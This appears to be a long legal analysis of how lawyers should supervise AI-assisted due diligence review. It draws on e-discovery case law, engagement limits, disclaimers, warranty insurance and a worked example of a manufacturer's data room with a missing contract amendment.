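The fifth opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2004), from the federal court for the Southern District of New York, is the decision courts quote most often on overseeing a client's search for documents. Laura Zubulake had sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination. UBS's lawyers told employees several times to keep relevant emails, but never asked one important employee for any files. They knew that another employee, Tong, kept material on Zubulake in an "archive", but did not find out that this was an ordinary file on Tong's computer.

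Zubulake received emails from both employees about 22 months after she asked for them. One appeared to contradict a senior human-resources employee, who had denied under oath having known about Zubulake's complaint during discussions of her dismissal. At least one other email was permanently lost and is known only from references in other correspondence.

The judge held that lawyers must actively make sure that someone identifies and searches every source of relevant information. They should learn how the client stores its data and speak to the people most involved. But they do not have to supervise every step, and a source that turns up later does not prove that they made too little effort. The judge put most of the blame on UBS, because its employees had deleted emails against clear instructions, and decided that the jury could infer that the lost emails would have hurt the bank's case.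 Courts still rely on the opinion, and the citation site Syfert lists a New York decision from January 2025 that quotes it.

### Taking the client's word

In *Brown v. Tellermate Holdings Ltd* (2014), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, Tellermate's lawyers never questioned what their client told them. Robert and Christine Brown lost their sales jobs at Tellermate in 2011 and sued for age discrimination. The Browns asked for the sales records that staff kept in Salesforce, an online database, to show that younger colleagues had not outsold them.

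For months, Tellermate's lawyers incorrectly replied that the company could not retrieve the records and that its contract with Salesforce forbade it to share them. At least one Tellermate employee had administrator access the whole time, and the lawyers apparently never worked out who that was. Christine Brown's sworn statement that employees could open the records was a clear warning. The claim that the company could not retrieve them was also implausible, because a company would be unlikely to pay for a sales database that its own salespeople could not read.

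People at Tellermate had been able to change the records for more than two years before the company handed them over. The judge barred Tellermate from arguing that it had dismissed the Browns for poor performance, and ordered the company and its lawyers to pay the Browns' costs jointly. The Browns also suspected that Tellermate was withholding board minutes, but the judge took no action on that point because they could not show that any more existed.

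The judge repeated a list of steps that the same court had set out in 1995 for "any careful and conscientious lawyer". The lawyer should identify the people responsible for the subject and everyone likely to have written, received or kept relevant documents, interview them and retrieve what they have. The lawyer should then read those documents for signs of other documents or people, and follow up. A lawyer who did this with the manufacturer's supply contract would see from the fourth amendment that the third was missing, and ask for it.

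In *DR Distributors, LLC v. 21 Century Smoking, Inc.* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, DR Distributors had sued a rival electronic cigarette company and its owner, Brent Duke, over a trademark. Duke's lawyers relied on him to gather the evidence and gave no written instruction to preserve it. A vendor copied the hard drives of the company's computers, but not its web-based email, and nobody collected its Yahoo chats, so even a perfect review of the drives would have missed both. Some of the messages were gone by the time the lawyers looked for them.

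In a summary of the decision, Sidley reports the judge's view that a lawyer may have to cross-examine a client about where documents are. Clients can still search their own files if the lawyer instructs them properly, makes a reasonable inquiry into the result and keeps a record of what they did. The judge ordered Duke to pay half of the other side's legal fees for the dispute, which would probably exceed $1 million, and two of the former lawyers to pay the other half. The lawyers could not shift all the blame to their client, although the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in a later order, counted more than 20 clear misrepresentations by Duke.

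In June 2025, a New York federal court found a breach of Rule 26(g) in *Grullon v. Lewis*, where two defendants had searched their own devices and accounts with little or no oversight. One of them had been a minor for much of the case. According to Berman, the court held that a lawyer may not assume a client's collection is complete and must check for significant gaps.

None of these cases involved generative AI, and there appears to be no ruling yet on a generative AI review of an incomplete collection. The duty should not depend on the tool, because documents are collected before the software is used. In *Generative AI in eDiscovery Review*, Johnson, who works for an e-discovery company, argues that the existing rules and sampling methods are adequate for the new tools. Johnson reports 98% recall in a review of 51,000 documents and suggests that written instructions can help software find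 rare kinds of document that older tools overlooked. That advantage also does not extend to documents outside the 51,000.

### What carries over to due diligence

These duties fall on the side that holds the documents, which in an acquisition is the seller. No court rule makes the seller's lawyer certify that the data room is complete. The buyer's lawyers, like Zubulake and the Browns, must work with what the other side supplies, so the decisions do not make them responsible for the seller's search. But the decisions do show what judges consider basic steps for assembling a complete set of documents, and an expert could cite those steps in a malpractice claim.

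Zubulake and the Browns had powers that a buyer lacks. Zubulake found the missing files by questioning UBS employees under oath, and the Browns got a court order. A buyer can only ask, and its strongest threat is to walk away, which is weaker if another bidder is waiting. The Browns had also used the database themselves, so they recognised a false answer. A buyer has never worked inside the target company, and its lawyers may have nothing to compare the seller's answer with.

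A buyer can question how a seller searched its files more freely than one side in a lawsuit can question the other. Federal judges generally do not let a party investigate its opponent's search without evidence that something went wrong. In *LKQ Corporation v. Kia Motors America* (2023), which Sidley summarises, a magistrate judge in Illinois refused such an investigation because the plaintiff had not shown a specific and material failure. A buyer's lawyers need no such evidence to ask, on the first day, who gathered the supply contracts, which systems that person searched, and whether the purchasing department keeps signed amendments in its email. The seller may refuse to answer, but the buyer can take the refusal into account before it signs.

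The reasoning in *Biomet* does not fit due diligence well. Judge Miller was weighing millions of dollars against extra documents, many of which would probably have repeated what the plaintiffs already had. Asking the manufacturer for its third amendment takes one email, and no other document contains the supplier's right to leave. The more useful half of the 2023 protocol for a buyer is its rule that one important and unique document is enough to reject a filter.

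Deal teams also create gaps like the one in Biomet. A team might load only the "Material Contracts" folder into the AI tool, or leave out every contract below a certain value. It still has access to the excluded files, so it can sample them. If it left out 1,500 files and a lawyer finds nothing that matters in a random sample of 100, then by the 3/*n* rule as many as 45 of the 1,500 could still matter. That may be acceptable for small purchase orders, but the sample would probably miss a supply contract filed under "Correspondence".

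The seller's promises in the purchase agreement partly replace the lawyer's certificate. If the seller promises that the buyer has received complete copies of all material contracts, a missing amendment breaks that promise even if the seller searched carefully, unless the wording covers only what the seller knew. In that sense the promise is stricter than Rule 26(g), which requires only a reasonable inquiry. But the buyer's remedy is normally money after closing, whereas a judge in litigation can order a party to produce the missing document while it is still useful.

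A seller can also make such a promise without asking anyone in the purchasing department. The buyer's lawyers would then be relying on the same kind of unchecked answer that Tellermate gave its own lawyers, so they still need to know what the seller based the promise on.

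## Can a lawyer narrow the duty through the engagement, the report or insurance?

A seller's promise in the purchase agreement moves some of the cost of a missing document from the buyer to the seller. Lawyers can also try to limit their own share by agreeing to do less, by stating in the report what it covers, or by relying on insurance and the AI vendor's contract. Agreeing to do less works best when the client knows exactly what it is giving up. Disclaimers protect a firm much better against claims over documents it never received than over files it received and did not read.

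### Agreeing to do less

Under Model Rule 1.2(c), a lawyer may limit the scope of the work if the limit is reasonable in the circumstances and the client gives informed consent. The comments in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015), which has the same wording, allow the client to rule out steps it considers too costly. The lawyer must still work competently, but the agreed limit affects how thorough the work must be. The comments treat a limit as unreasonable if it leaves too little time for advice the client can rely on. A buyer could therefore agree that its lawyers will not read small purchase orders, but an agreement to skip the manufacturer's main supply contract would be hard to defend.

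The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld such a limit in *Nomura Asset Capital Corporation v. Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft LLP* (2015), a case about a document the lawyers never saw. Nomura had sold investors a pool of 156 commercial mortgages. To get a tax benefit, it needed the land and buildings securing each loan to be worth at least 80% of the loan. One $50 million loan was on a Chicago hospital, so its land and buildings had to be worth at least $40 million. An appraiser valued the hospital at $68 million, but the land and buildings made up only about $31 million of that.

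Nomura's law firm, Cadwalader, did not ask for the appraisal before writing an opinion that the pool qualified. The hospital later went bankrupt, and Nomura paid $67.5 million to settle a lawsuit over the loan. It then sued Cadwalader. The court dismissed the claim because Nomura had undertaken to review the appraisals itself, and the firm had told Nomura that it would not check them unless asked.

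Cadwalader conceded that a red flag would have obliged it to look further. Nomura argued that the firm had received one, a faxed summary of the hospital loan that mentioned the hospital's operations as part of the security. The court disagreed, because the summary also gave the value as $68 million, far above the required $40 million.

A buyer's lawyers would have a weaker defence. Nomura had the appraisal and knew the test, so it could do the work it had kept for itself. The company buying the manufacturer has no copy of the third amendment, and it hired lawyers to find out what is in the contracts. The fourth amendment also refers to the missing document by number, a much clearer warning than the hospital summary.

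### Capping the firm's liability

A firm that has agreed to do less is still liable if it does the agreed work carelessly. Under Rule 1.8(h)(1), American lawyers may not limit their malpractice liability in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. The Legal Ethics Project, which answers lawyers' questions, considered a firm that wanted to cap its liability at its $25 million of primary malpractice cover, and answered that the rule forbids the cap unless the client has such a lawyer.

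The State Bar of Michigan quotes a source that calls this condition a "formidable hurdle", and explains that a client who merely consults another lawyer does not meet it. A clause saying that the firm is not responsible for its AI tool's mistakes would probably have to meet the same condition. A large buyer might be able to meet it through its in-house lawyers, but a family business buying a competitor may have none.

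English law is more permissive. Solicitors may cap their liability, but under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 a term limiting liability for negligence must be reasonable. Mishcon de Reya explains that courts judge reasonableness by what the parties knew, or should have considered, when they made the contract. In one case, a project manager had promised to carry £10 million of insurance but capped its liability at its fees. According to Mills & Reeve, the court rejected the cap because it would have made the insurance "illusory". Mondaq's *Limitation clause in business contract not unreasonable* describes another case, in which the court accepted a cap at the lower of the fee and £50,000, partly because the two businesses had equal bargaining power.

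In 2026 the High Court considered a cap on solicitors' liability in a claim against Kennedys Dubai. Kelly (2026) reports that the Act did not apply because English law did not govern the firm's engagement, but the judge remarked that the cap would have failed the test anyway. That remark does not bind later courts. Dimitrova thinks that disclaimers about AI in engagement letters are unlikely to hold unless the client has expressly accepted the risk, which most clients have not.

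### What "documents supplied" covers

Lawyers also limit their responsibility by stating what they assumed. In 2008 Marc Dreier, then a New York lawyer, asked Fortress Credit to take part in a $50 million loan to companies controlled by the property developer Sheldon Solow. The lenders required an opinion from an independent law firm that the loan papers were valid and binding. Dechert wrote the opinion using papers that Dreier supplied. Dreier had forged the signatures, and Solow's companies knew nothing about the loan.

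In *Fortress Credit Corp. v Dechert LLP* (2011), the New York Appellate Division, First Department, dismissed lenders' claims against a law firm over its legal opinion. The lenders were not Dechert's clients, so they could not sue for malpractice. Dechert might still have owed them a duty of care, because it had addressed the opinion to them and knew they would rely on it. But the lenders had not told the firm to look beyond the specified documents or to investigate whether the deal was genuine. The opinion stated that Dechert had assumed the signatures were genuine and had not checked the facts, and the lenders' own lawyers had reviewed it before accepting it. Six months later, the same court dismissed a nearly identical suit against another firm (New York Appellate Division, First Department, 2012).

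The same court was less lenient about an unqualified statement in *Remediation Capital Funding v. Noto* (2017). A borrower's lawyer had told a lender in writing that the purchase documents did not violate any other agreement (Meyer Suozzi 2017). In the decision, quoted by the Commercial Division Blog, the court revived the lender's claims even though the lender had done no due diligence of its own. "No material contract has a change-of-control clause" is also unqualified. A lawyer could instead write "we found none in the files we read, and assumed that the seller supplied every amendment," which states the assumption.

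An assumption gives little protection to a firm that has reason to doubt it. In *Fortress* the court noted that Dechert had no reason to suspect a forgery. In *Dean Foods* a Massachusetts law firm lost despite similar wording, and the partner responsible for the letter knew of a past criminal investigation. *Fortress* also concerned lenders who were not the firm's clients, and a firm owes its own client more.

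Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers write that their report covers only documents supplied to them. This is accurate for the third amendment, which the seller never supplied, although the fourth amendment's reference to it weakens the defence. But the seller did supply the 120 scans. A buyer would naturally take the disclaimer to mean that the lawyers had reviewed them, so it would make the report more misleading.

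No ruling appears to address whether such wording protects a firm whose software failed to read a file. The firm would have a weak argument that it does, since courts generally interpret unclear wording against whoever drafted it. The word "reviewed" is also unclear, because a buyer may assume that a person read the contracts.

Lenders and insurers may rely on the report too, and English courts have sometimes upheld disclaimers against such readers. Gowling WLG's *Court ruling is good news for auditors* describes a 2015 claim by Barclays against the auditors Grant Thornton. The judge upheld a disclaimer that appeared in the first two paragraphs of a two-page report, although the bank's employee claimed not to have read it. Mondaq's *How effective are Bannerman disclaimers* describes a later case in which the court let a company buyer's negligence claim go ahead despite a similar disclaimer.

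### What the client must be told

Under the Model Rules, consent is informed only if the lawyer has explained the material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. A line in the engagement letter saying that the firm may use AI explains neither. The buyer needs to know which contracts only software will read, how the firm has tested that software, and how many errors the test could have missed. It also needs to know the alternative and its cost. Reading the 120 scans at half an hour each would take 60 hours, and a buyer about to spend $200 million may be willing to pay for that.

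The lawyers cannot explain all of this at the start, because they sign the engagement letter before anyone knows which files will be unreadable. Before the buyer signs the purchase agreement, they therefore have to give it a list of what nobody has read and name any document that seems to be missing. If they wait until the final report, the buyer may not have time to choose the alternative.

Lawyers should also put the limit in writing. In an earlier ruling in the same case, *Nomura Asset Capital Corp. v Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft LLP* (2014), the New York Appellate Division, First Department, relied heavily on a former Nomura executive's testimony about advice given more than ten years before. Cadwalader was fortunate that a former employee of its client agreed with its account.

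### The seller's promises and the insurer's questions

In many deals, if the seller's promises prove false, the buyer claims on an insurance policy instead of against the seller. Americans call this representations and warranties insurance, and Europeans call it warranty and indemnity insurance. Timothy Grosso, an underwriter, says in Financier Worldwide's *Managing transactional risk* (2026) that the cover is typically only 10% of the purchase price. On a $200 million purchase, such a policy would pay at most $20 million. If losing its main supplier made the manufacturer worth $50 million less, the buyer would bear at least $30 million of the loss.

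Policies differ on whether they cover what was in the data room. According to DLA Piper's *W&I vs. RWI* (2026), European insurers usually treat everything in the data room as disclosed to the buyer, and American insurers do not. A $20 million policy would also cost less in Europe, about $100,000 to $300,000 at typical rates, compared with $500,000 to $700,000 or more in the United States.

Suppose the seller has promised that no material contract lets the other party terminate it because of the sale, but a supplier's contract does. The table shows the likely result, depending on where the supplier's termination right was.

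| Where the right was | Typical European policy | Typical American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Third amendment, never uploaded | Probably covered, though the insurer may point to the reference in the fourth | Probably covered |
| One of the 120 unread scans | Probably not covered | Covered, unless the insurer excluded unread files |
| A contract the AI wrongly cleared | Probably not covered | Probably covered |

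Under a typical European insurance policy, the insurer treats the buyer as knowing what is in the data room, so an unread file there is worse for the buyer than a missing one. DLA Piper notes that a buyer can pay extra for a policy that does not treat the data room as disclosed.

Insurers have begun to ask how lawyers use AI. *Utilising AI in Due Diligence for W&I insurance*, by the broker Marsh, says that insurers accept AI review if lawyers check it and stand behind the report, but will not support due diligence that is purely AI-generated. For large sets of similar contracts, lawyers read the template, have the software flag departures from it, and then check a sample. In one deal, insurers accepted a 1% sample of about 10,000 tenancy agreements. Even if those 100 contained no errors, by the 3/*n* rule as many as 300 of the 10,000 could be wrong. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for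 standard tenancies, but not for a handful of supply contracts.

None of these steps tests whether the documents are complete. Insurers ask about the scope of the work and may exclude the 120 unread scans if the buyer discloses them. In the Financier Worldwide discussion, insurance broker David Seno describes a useful compromise in which the insurer removes the exclusion once the buyer finishes the work after the policy starts.

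The AI exclusions now appearing in these policies mostly concern the target company's own AI systems. Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) discusses exclusions for claims such as those about the target's training data or faulty outputs. Insurers have so far responded to AI review by the buyer's lawyers more by changing their questions than by changing their exclusions.

### When the seller hides a document

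Lawyers can argue that when a seller conceals an amendment, the buyer should seek a remedy under the seller's promise. The seller knows what it signed and can easily search its own files, while the buyer's lawyers cannot find a document that has left no trace. Making the lawyers pay would require them to insure the buyer against the seller's dishonesty, and they would charge for it.

This is convincing when nothing pointed to the missing document. But sellers increasingly leave buyers with no claim against them except for fraud, so otherwise buyers can recover only from the insurer. Hilary Weiss, who runs an insurer's Americas business, asks in the same discussion whether such sellers still have enough reason to disclose carefully. The insurance also expires, usually after three years for general promises under American policies and two under European ones, according to DLA Piper.

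The argument does not help a firm that overlooked a reference to the missing amendment, and it does not apply to the 120 scans, which the seller did not hide.

### The vendor and the malpractice insurer

Law firms may recover little from the company that sold them the software. The firm that wrote to The Legal Ethics Project said that many of its vendors limit their liability to their fees or another fixed sum. If a vendor charged $20,000 for the manufacturer's review and capped its liability at its fee, the firm could recover at most $20,000 of a $50 million loss, and it could not impose the same cap on its client. The firm may have no claim against the vendor if the vendor stated in its documentation that the software cannot read poor scans. Legal Futures' *AI risk* (2026) adds that a vendor's indemnity offers little protection against breaches of professional rules or damage to a firm's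 reputation.

The firm's own malpractice insurance matters more. EPIC, an insurance broker, surveyed 13 malpractice insurers that together cover more than 80% of America's 200 highest-earning law firms. Seven reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Insurers in earlier surveys had worried about AI but had not seen such claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). The survey result counts insurers, not claims, and does not show how many claims involved document review. Invented citations may account for much of the increase.

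Deal work already produces the largest malpractice claims. *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that only one of the 15 claims above $100 million in the survey appears to have come from litigation.

Malpractice policies still seem to cover most AI mistakes. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, Sean Burke, a broker, says the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion. But some insurers have started to add exclusions or lower limits, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). Big “I”'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* warns that a broad exclusion would bar coverage for a negligence claim over an AI contract-review tool. Even without an exclusion, an insurer might argue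 that a lawyer who used unchecked AI output did not provide the "professional service" that the policy covers.

Such an exclusion would not reduce what the firm owes its client, but it could leave the firm unable to pay. Before hiring the firm, a buyer can ask about exclusions as well as how the firm uses AI.

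## What should supervision of an AI due diligence review consist of?

No regulator appears to have published a standard for supervising an AI due diligence review, but the conduct rules, court decisions and tests used by litigators cover most of what one would need. Together they suggest seven steps. Three are for finding documents the AI never read, two are for testing its answers, and two are for making sure that a lawyer and the client hear about anything still unresolved.

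The table applies the steps to the manufacturer's 4,000 files. "Required" means that the American conduct rules leave a lawyer little room to skip the step, and "recommended" means that a named source advises it. "Inference" means that the step follows from the rules or from litigation practice, but no authority seems to prescribe it for deals. The hours are rough estimates that assume each document takes half an hour to read.

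| Step | Who does it | Hours | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the data room against the request list | Junior lawyer with software | 10 | Required for important documents, otherwise inference |
| Account for every file as read, failed or excluded, and read the failures | Junior lawyer | 62 | Inference from the duty of competence |
| List documents that other files mention but the data room lacks | Software, then junior lawyer | 12 | Recommended by a court for litigators, inference for deals |
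| Plant known clauses to test the tool | Firm's technology staff and a deal lawyer | 20 | Testing recommended by the ABA, planting is inference |
| Read the main contracts in full, check the findings and sample the rest | Deal lawyers | 162 | Sampling recommended by Grossman and Cormack for litigation, inference for deals |
| Give every gap to a named lawyer | Supervising lawyer | 8 | Supervision required, naming one person is inference |
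| Tell the client what nobody reviewed | Supervising lawyer | 6 | Required if it could affect the client's decision |

### Finding what the AI never read

Wilkie, Southee and colleagues (2026), of the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, write in *M&A-I?* that effective supervision requires carefully assessing whether AI output is accurate and complete. An AI summary can cover everything in a data room that is missing documents, so the assessment has to start with the files.

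A junior lawyer first matches the data room against the request list. Software can do most of this, but it may treat a request as answered once any matching file arrives. The seller of the manufacturer uploaded the main supply contract and three of its four amendments, so such a tool would mark the request complete. The junior should record whether the answer to each request is full, partial or missing, and compare the contracts received with a list of the suppliers the manufacturer pays most.

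An AI agent can fail to match related documents when a company appears under several names. In Legal Futures' *AI can interrogate your contracts* (2026), Catherine Carroll of iManage, which sells document management software, describes a company whose papers appear under its registered name, a brand, an abbreviation, a former name and an overseas affiliate. A lawyer sees that the papers belong together, but an AI agent may treat the names as five companies and separate the amendments from the main agreement. A junior can prevent this by listing each main supplier's names before the review starts.

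The junior then labels every file as read, failed or excluded. The totals must add up to the number of files on the data room's index. For the manufacturer, they are 3,880 read, 120 failed and none excluded. An exclusion needs a reason and the name of the lawyer who approved it. "Read" should mean that the software extracted the text and passed it to the model, since a file can upload successfully and still exceed a size limit. A 40-page PDF that yields only 200 words has probably failed too. The junior repeats the count whenever the seller adds files.

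A person then reads the 120 failed scans, which takes about 60 hours. Spending three minutes on each one first to identify it takes six hours and lets the team start with documents that involve a main supplier. A better text-recognition tool may recover some of the files, but someone should check its text against the page, because bad scans also produce plausible errors.

The software also lists every document mentioned in another file, and the junior looks for each one on the index. In the manufacturer's files, the software finds that the fourth amendment refers to the third, which is not on the index. The junior checks that the third amendment is not filed under another name or inside a longer PDF. The deal lawyer then asks the seller for it, and asks who searched for it and where they looked.

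If the purchasing department finds the amendment in its email, the lawyers can read the supplier's termination right while the buyer still has time to ask for a waiver. If the seller cannot find it, the buyer could ask the supplier, which probably has a copy. Doing so would reveal the sale, so the buyer needs the seller's consent, but a buyer that depends on one supplier would probably want to speak to it before closing anyway.

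### Testing what it did read

Grossman and Cormack tell litigators to test a tool before they use it and to test the result afterwards, because neither test replaces the other. They compare this to surgery, where a surgeon should use a procedure that has worked on similar patients and still examine each patient after the operation.

Lawyers can test the tool before relying on it by planting known clauses. Suppose the team adds 30 contracts, each with a change-of-control clause, and the tool finds all 30. By the 3/*n* rule, it probably misses no more than about 10% of similar clauses. A random sample would contain too few of these clauses to show this.

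The planted contracts should be difficult. Some should have the clause only in an amendment, some should refer to a "transfer of a majority of the voting shares", and a few should be poor scans. One should have an amendment missing from its sequence, to test whether the tool reports the gap. The team should use public or invented contracts, since those from another client's deal are confidential. It must remove the planted contracts before anyone drafts the report. Grossman and Cormack suggest invented documents only for training software, so using them as a test extends their advice.

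After the AI's review, the lawyers read the ten main contracts and their amendments in full, which takes perhaps ten hours. They read the source passage for each of the 40 change-of-control clauses the AI reported, which takes another two. They then draw 300 of the 3,880 files at random and read each one before looking at the AI's answers.

If all 300 sampled files are free of errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, but as many as 39 of the 3,880 files could still contain an error. Drawing all 300 from the 2,000 contracts would lower that limit to 20, but it would leave out any contract that the tool had wrongly filed as correspondence, so sampling from all the files is safer.

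The clean sample provides no information about the missing third amendment. It has only about an 8% chance of including the fourth, and even then the reader would mark the AI's answer correct, because the fourth amendment contains no change-of-control clause. The sample could reveal the gap only if readers were also told to note references to documents they had not seen.

As a further check, lawyers can search the "none found" contracts for likely phrases. Grossman and Cormack liken such searches to audit sampling in accounting and consider them very effective when relevant documents are rare and lawyers can anticipate what the hard ones look like. Change-of-control clauses meet both conditions.

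### Closing the gaps and reporting the rest

Each gap goes to a named lawyer, who records what is missing, whom the team asked and the outcome. The outcome is acceptable only if the team obtained and read the document, the seller explained in writing why it does not exist, or the client knows the gap is still open. Lawyers can easily ignore a log that nobody is responsible for, as they ignored the count of unreadable files in the original version of the manufacturer's deal.

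Lawyers should tell the client about any open gaps before it signs. Wilkie and colleagues recommend telling directors how AI supported the due diligence, which checks the lawyers performed and what risks remain. Directors can act on such a report without knowing how the software works. For the manufacturer, it might say: "Software read 3,880 files and lawyers read the other 120. Lawyers also read the ten largest contracts in full. A random check of 300 of the software's files found no errors, but up to about 39 of the 3,880 could still contain one. The seller has not found the third amendment to the main supply contract, and we advise against signing without it."

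### Who is responsible for what

The managing partner chooses the tools, writes the firm's policy on them and arranges the training. Amendments proposed by the State Bar of California would make clear, in a comment to Rule 5.1, that managers must make reasonable efforts to establish policies on AI. A firm without such systems can be ordered to pay costs. Wilkie and colleagues describe a 2025 Australian case, *Murray v State of Victoria*, in which the court ordered a law firm to pay the other parties' costs after nobody had checked the output of its search tools.

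The managing partner is also best placed to test tools thoroughly, because the firm can spread the cost over many deals. Grossman and Cormack suggest trying a new tool on documents that the firm has already reviewed well. They consider a second method more convincing, though nobody had used it when they wrote. Two equally qualified teams read the same sample, one as the benchmark and the other as a control. If the software agrees with the benchmark at least as often as the control team does, the firm has good evidence that the software performs as well as the firm's lawyers.

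The deal lawyer decides what the review covers, which contracts are material and which gaps the team may leave open. They sign off the report and cannot pass that responsibility to the vendor. Bloomberg Government advises lawyers to understand a tool's scope and limits before relying on it. It notes that some platforms were trained on standard commercial contracts and will miss subtle risks in specialised ones. The deal lawyer must also ask the buyer about its plans for the company, since these determine which clauses matter.

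The junior lawyer runs the lists, reads the failed files and reports problems. California's guidance, presented by Mohebbi and Brewer, expects junior lawyers to judge for themselves whether using AI as instructed is consistent with their duties. A junior who thinks the timetable leaves no room to read 120 scans should therefore tell the deal lawyer in writing, and the firm has to make it safe to do so.

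The vendor should disclose the tool's limits, list every file it skipped, keep a log of what it opened and warn the firm before changing the model. The conduct rules do not bind software companies, so the firm has to negotiate these duties into its contract with the vendor. Dimitrova, in a guest post for Legal Futures on what firms should demand of vendors, calls it a category error to treat AI systems like document storage, since they also draw inferences and generate text. A contract written for document storage would not mention model changes or skipped files.

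### When an agent chooses its own next steps

An AI agent chooses which files to open and when to stop, unlike software that asks the same questions about every contract. Meyers and Adler observe that an agent has "no license to lose or judgment to train", so a firm cannot supervise it mainly through the incentives and coaching that work on a junior lawyer.

Lawyers have to measure how much of the data room the AI covered. Carroll recommends logging what every agent retrieved and on whose behalf. A junior can compare that log with the data room's index and treat the review of any unopened file as failed, whatever the agent reported. A log entry may show only that the agent saw part of a file, so lawyers still need to read the main contracts themselves.

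The agent's authority also needs limits. According to California's guidance, lawyers must not let agents make substantive legal determinations without meaningful supervision, and agents that prioritise issues can end up shaping strategic decisions. Deciding that a folder is irrelevant, or that a missing amendment does not matter, is such a determination, so the agent may propose it but a lawyer should approve it. A lawyer should also review the agent's questions before they go to the seller, because a question can reveal what worries the buyer.

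Testing also has to change, because an agent may open different files each time it works through the same data room. One good result on planted clauses is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for fixed software, so the firm should run the test several times and look at the worst result. It can avoid much of the problem by asking fixed questions of every file in the first pass and using agents only for follow-up work, such as tracing the amendments to one supply contract.

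Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticises the bar's draft for never using the term "agentic AI", although the bar's non-binding guidance does cover agents. Firms' public assurances are general. Sugue reports that Ropes & Gray, for example, promises attorney oversight "at every stage" of the tools it deploys, including the one it is building with OpenAI. A client could ask what the attorney does at each stage.

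### Which checks an AI may perform itself

An AI can do much of the checking when it has a list to work from. Fasken notes that it can find gaps by comparing the questions asked by different advisers, track open requests, and flag contradictions between the seller's answers and documents. An AI can also extract every reference to another document. An ordinary program can count the files more reliably than a language model.

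People should decide priority, materiality and what a finding means for the purchase agreement. Fasken also reserves these decisions for human analysis. A lawyer may also notice that a seller is stalling on one question, which a tool given only the written answers can miss.

A checking AI needs some independence from the first one. Fasken warns that AI tends to be agreeable and may reinforce the buyer's reasons for wanting the deal. The lawyers should therefore ask the second system to find contracts that let a supplier leave, not to confirm that there are none. It should not see the first system's conclusions. The lawyers should also warn it that the seller's index may be incomplete, given how much AI judges trusted an incomplete record in the experiment by Shah, Kakade and Patel. A sensible rule would let an AI add gaps to the list but allow only a lawyer to remove them.

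### Four rival standards

Requiring a lawyer to read every material contract, as some lawyers would, can still miss material contracts, because lawyers have to decide which ones are material before reading them. A contract among the 120 scans might never make the list. If the list includes several hundred contracts, tired readers will make the mistakes that the software was supposed to prevent. The rule is easy to explain, though, and in the manufacturer's deal it would have revealed that an amendment was missing.

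In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Rafael Patron, who chairs the scientific committee of an Italian association of AI professionals, argues that supervision will become unworkable if it tries to re-examine everything. Patron would keep the list short by sorting tasks according to the consequences of an error, and puts document review in a middle band, between routine drafts and the advice on which a client makes a significant decision. That seems too low for a main supply contract, because a buyer may spend $200 million partly because of one answer about it. Sorting the contracts by consequence, as well as the tasks, would solve this.

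Others would accept a documented and tested process as enough. In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), Dimitrova writes that output checking "is not a primary control" and predicts that the English regulator will look for evidence of earlier steps, such as why the firm chose the system and what risks it identified when buying it. This is not the regulator's stated policy, and it undervalues output checks, which are still the only way to catch a misread clause. But it fits the manufacturer's deal well, since the lawyers there checked the output faithfully and went wrong earlier. Still, a firm could meet a process standard with a documented and tested process that doesn't check for missing files.

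The existing test of reasonable care may be enough without an AI-specific rule. Mohebbi and Brewer's report to the California bar's board takes roughly this position, and recommends reminding lawyers of their existing duties until AI raises problems that current rules do not adequately address. Dimitrova likewise expects no new category of obligation. The test is flexible enough to cover the manufacturer's case, because a competent lawyer would have asked about the 120 files. However, it gives a deal team little guidance in advance. *Competence in an AI world* (Legal Futures, 2026) points out that neither the SRA nor the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, offers a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI-assisted work is effective.

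Regulators could instead set minimum checks, which would help a junior who has to object to a partner's timetable. California is among the first states to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI explicitly, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, cited in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). Law360 reports that a New York City Bar committee wants a national framework in the Model Rules. But regulators have so far concentrated on invented citations. In its August 2026 warning notice, as Patron describes it, the SRA expects lawyers to put only genuine, relevant and verifiable authorities before a court, and says that relying on an AI's output is no defence. A rule can also be too broad, as California's first draft was in calling for verification of any output.

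These standards work better together. Reasonable care is a sound legal test, a tested process is the best evidence of it, and a person should read in full the contracts on which a business depends. Regulators could usefully add two minimum checks, requiring lawyers to account for every file and to tell the client what nobody read. These checks do not specify a sample size or type of model, so they should not become outdated quickly.

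### Cost, hindsight and the seller's control

The seven steps would take about 280 hours, or a week's work for seven lawyers. At $500 an hour, that would cost $140,000, or 0.07% of a $200 million purchase. Reading all 2,000 contracts would take 1,000 hours and still leave the 120 scans to read. The random sample accounts for more than half of the 280 hours. Cutting it from 300 files to 100 would save 100 hours, but the number of files that could contain an error would rise from 39 to about 116. The three steps that look for missing documents take only 24 hours, not counting the time to read the scans, so a firm that has to save money should not cut those steps first.

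In a small deal with 200 files, the lawyers could read the main contracts, account for every file and skip the random sample, provided they tell the client. California's guidance lets lawyers charge for time they actually spend reviewing AI output, and suggests flat fees for predictable work. A flat fee can discourage checking because every hour of it reduces the firm's profit, so the client should ask the firm to list the checks in the engagement letter.

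Fasken warns that excessive questions frustrate sellers, burden the company's managers and delay the deal. It advises buyers to be able to justify each question by the value or risk it concerns. A request for the third amendment easily meets that standard, but a request for every expired order form does not, so the lawyers can record those forms as not pursued.

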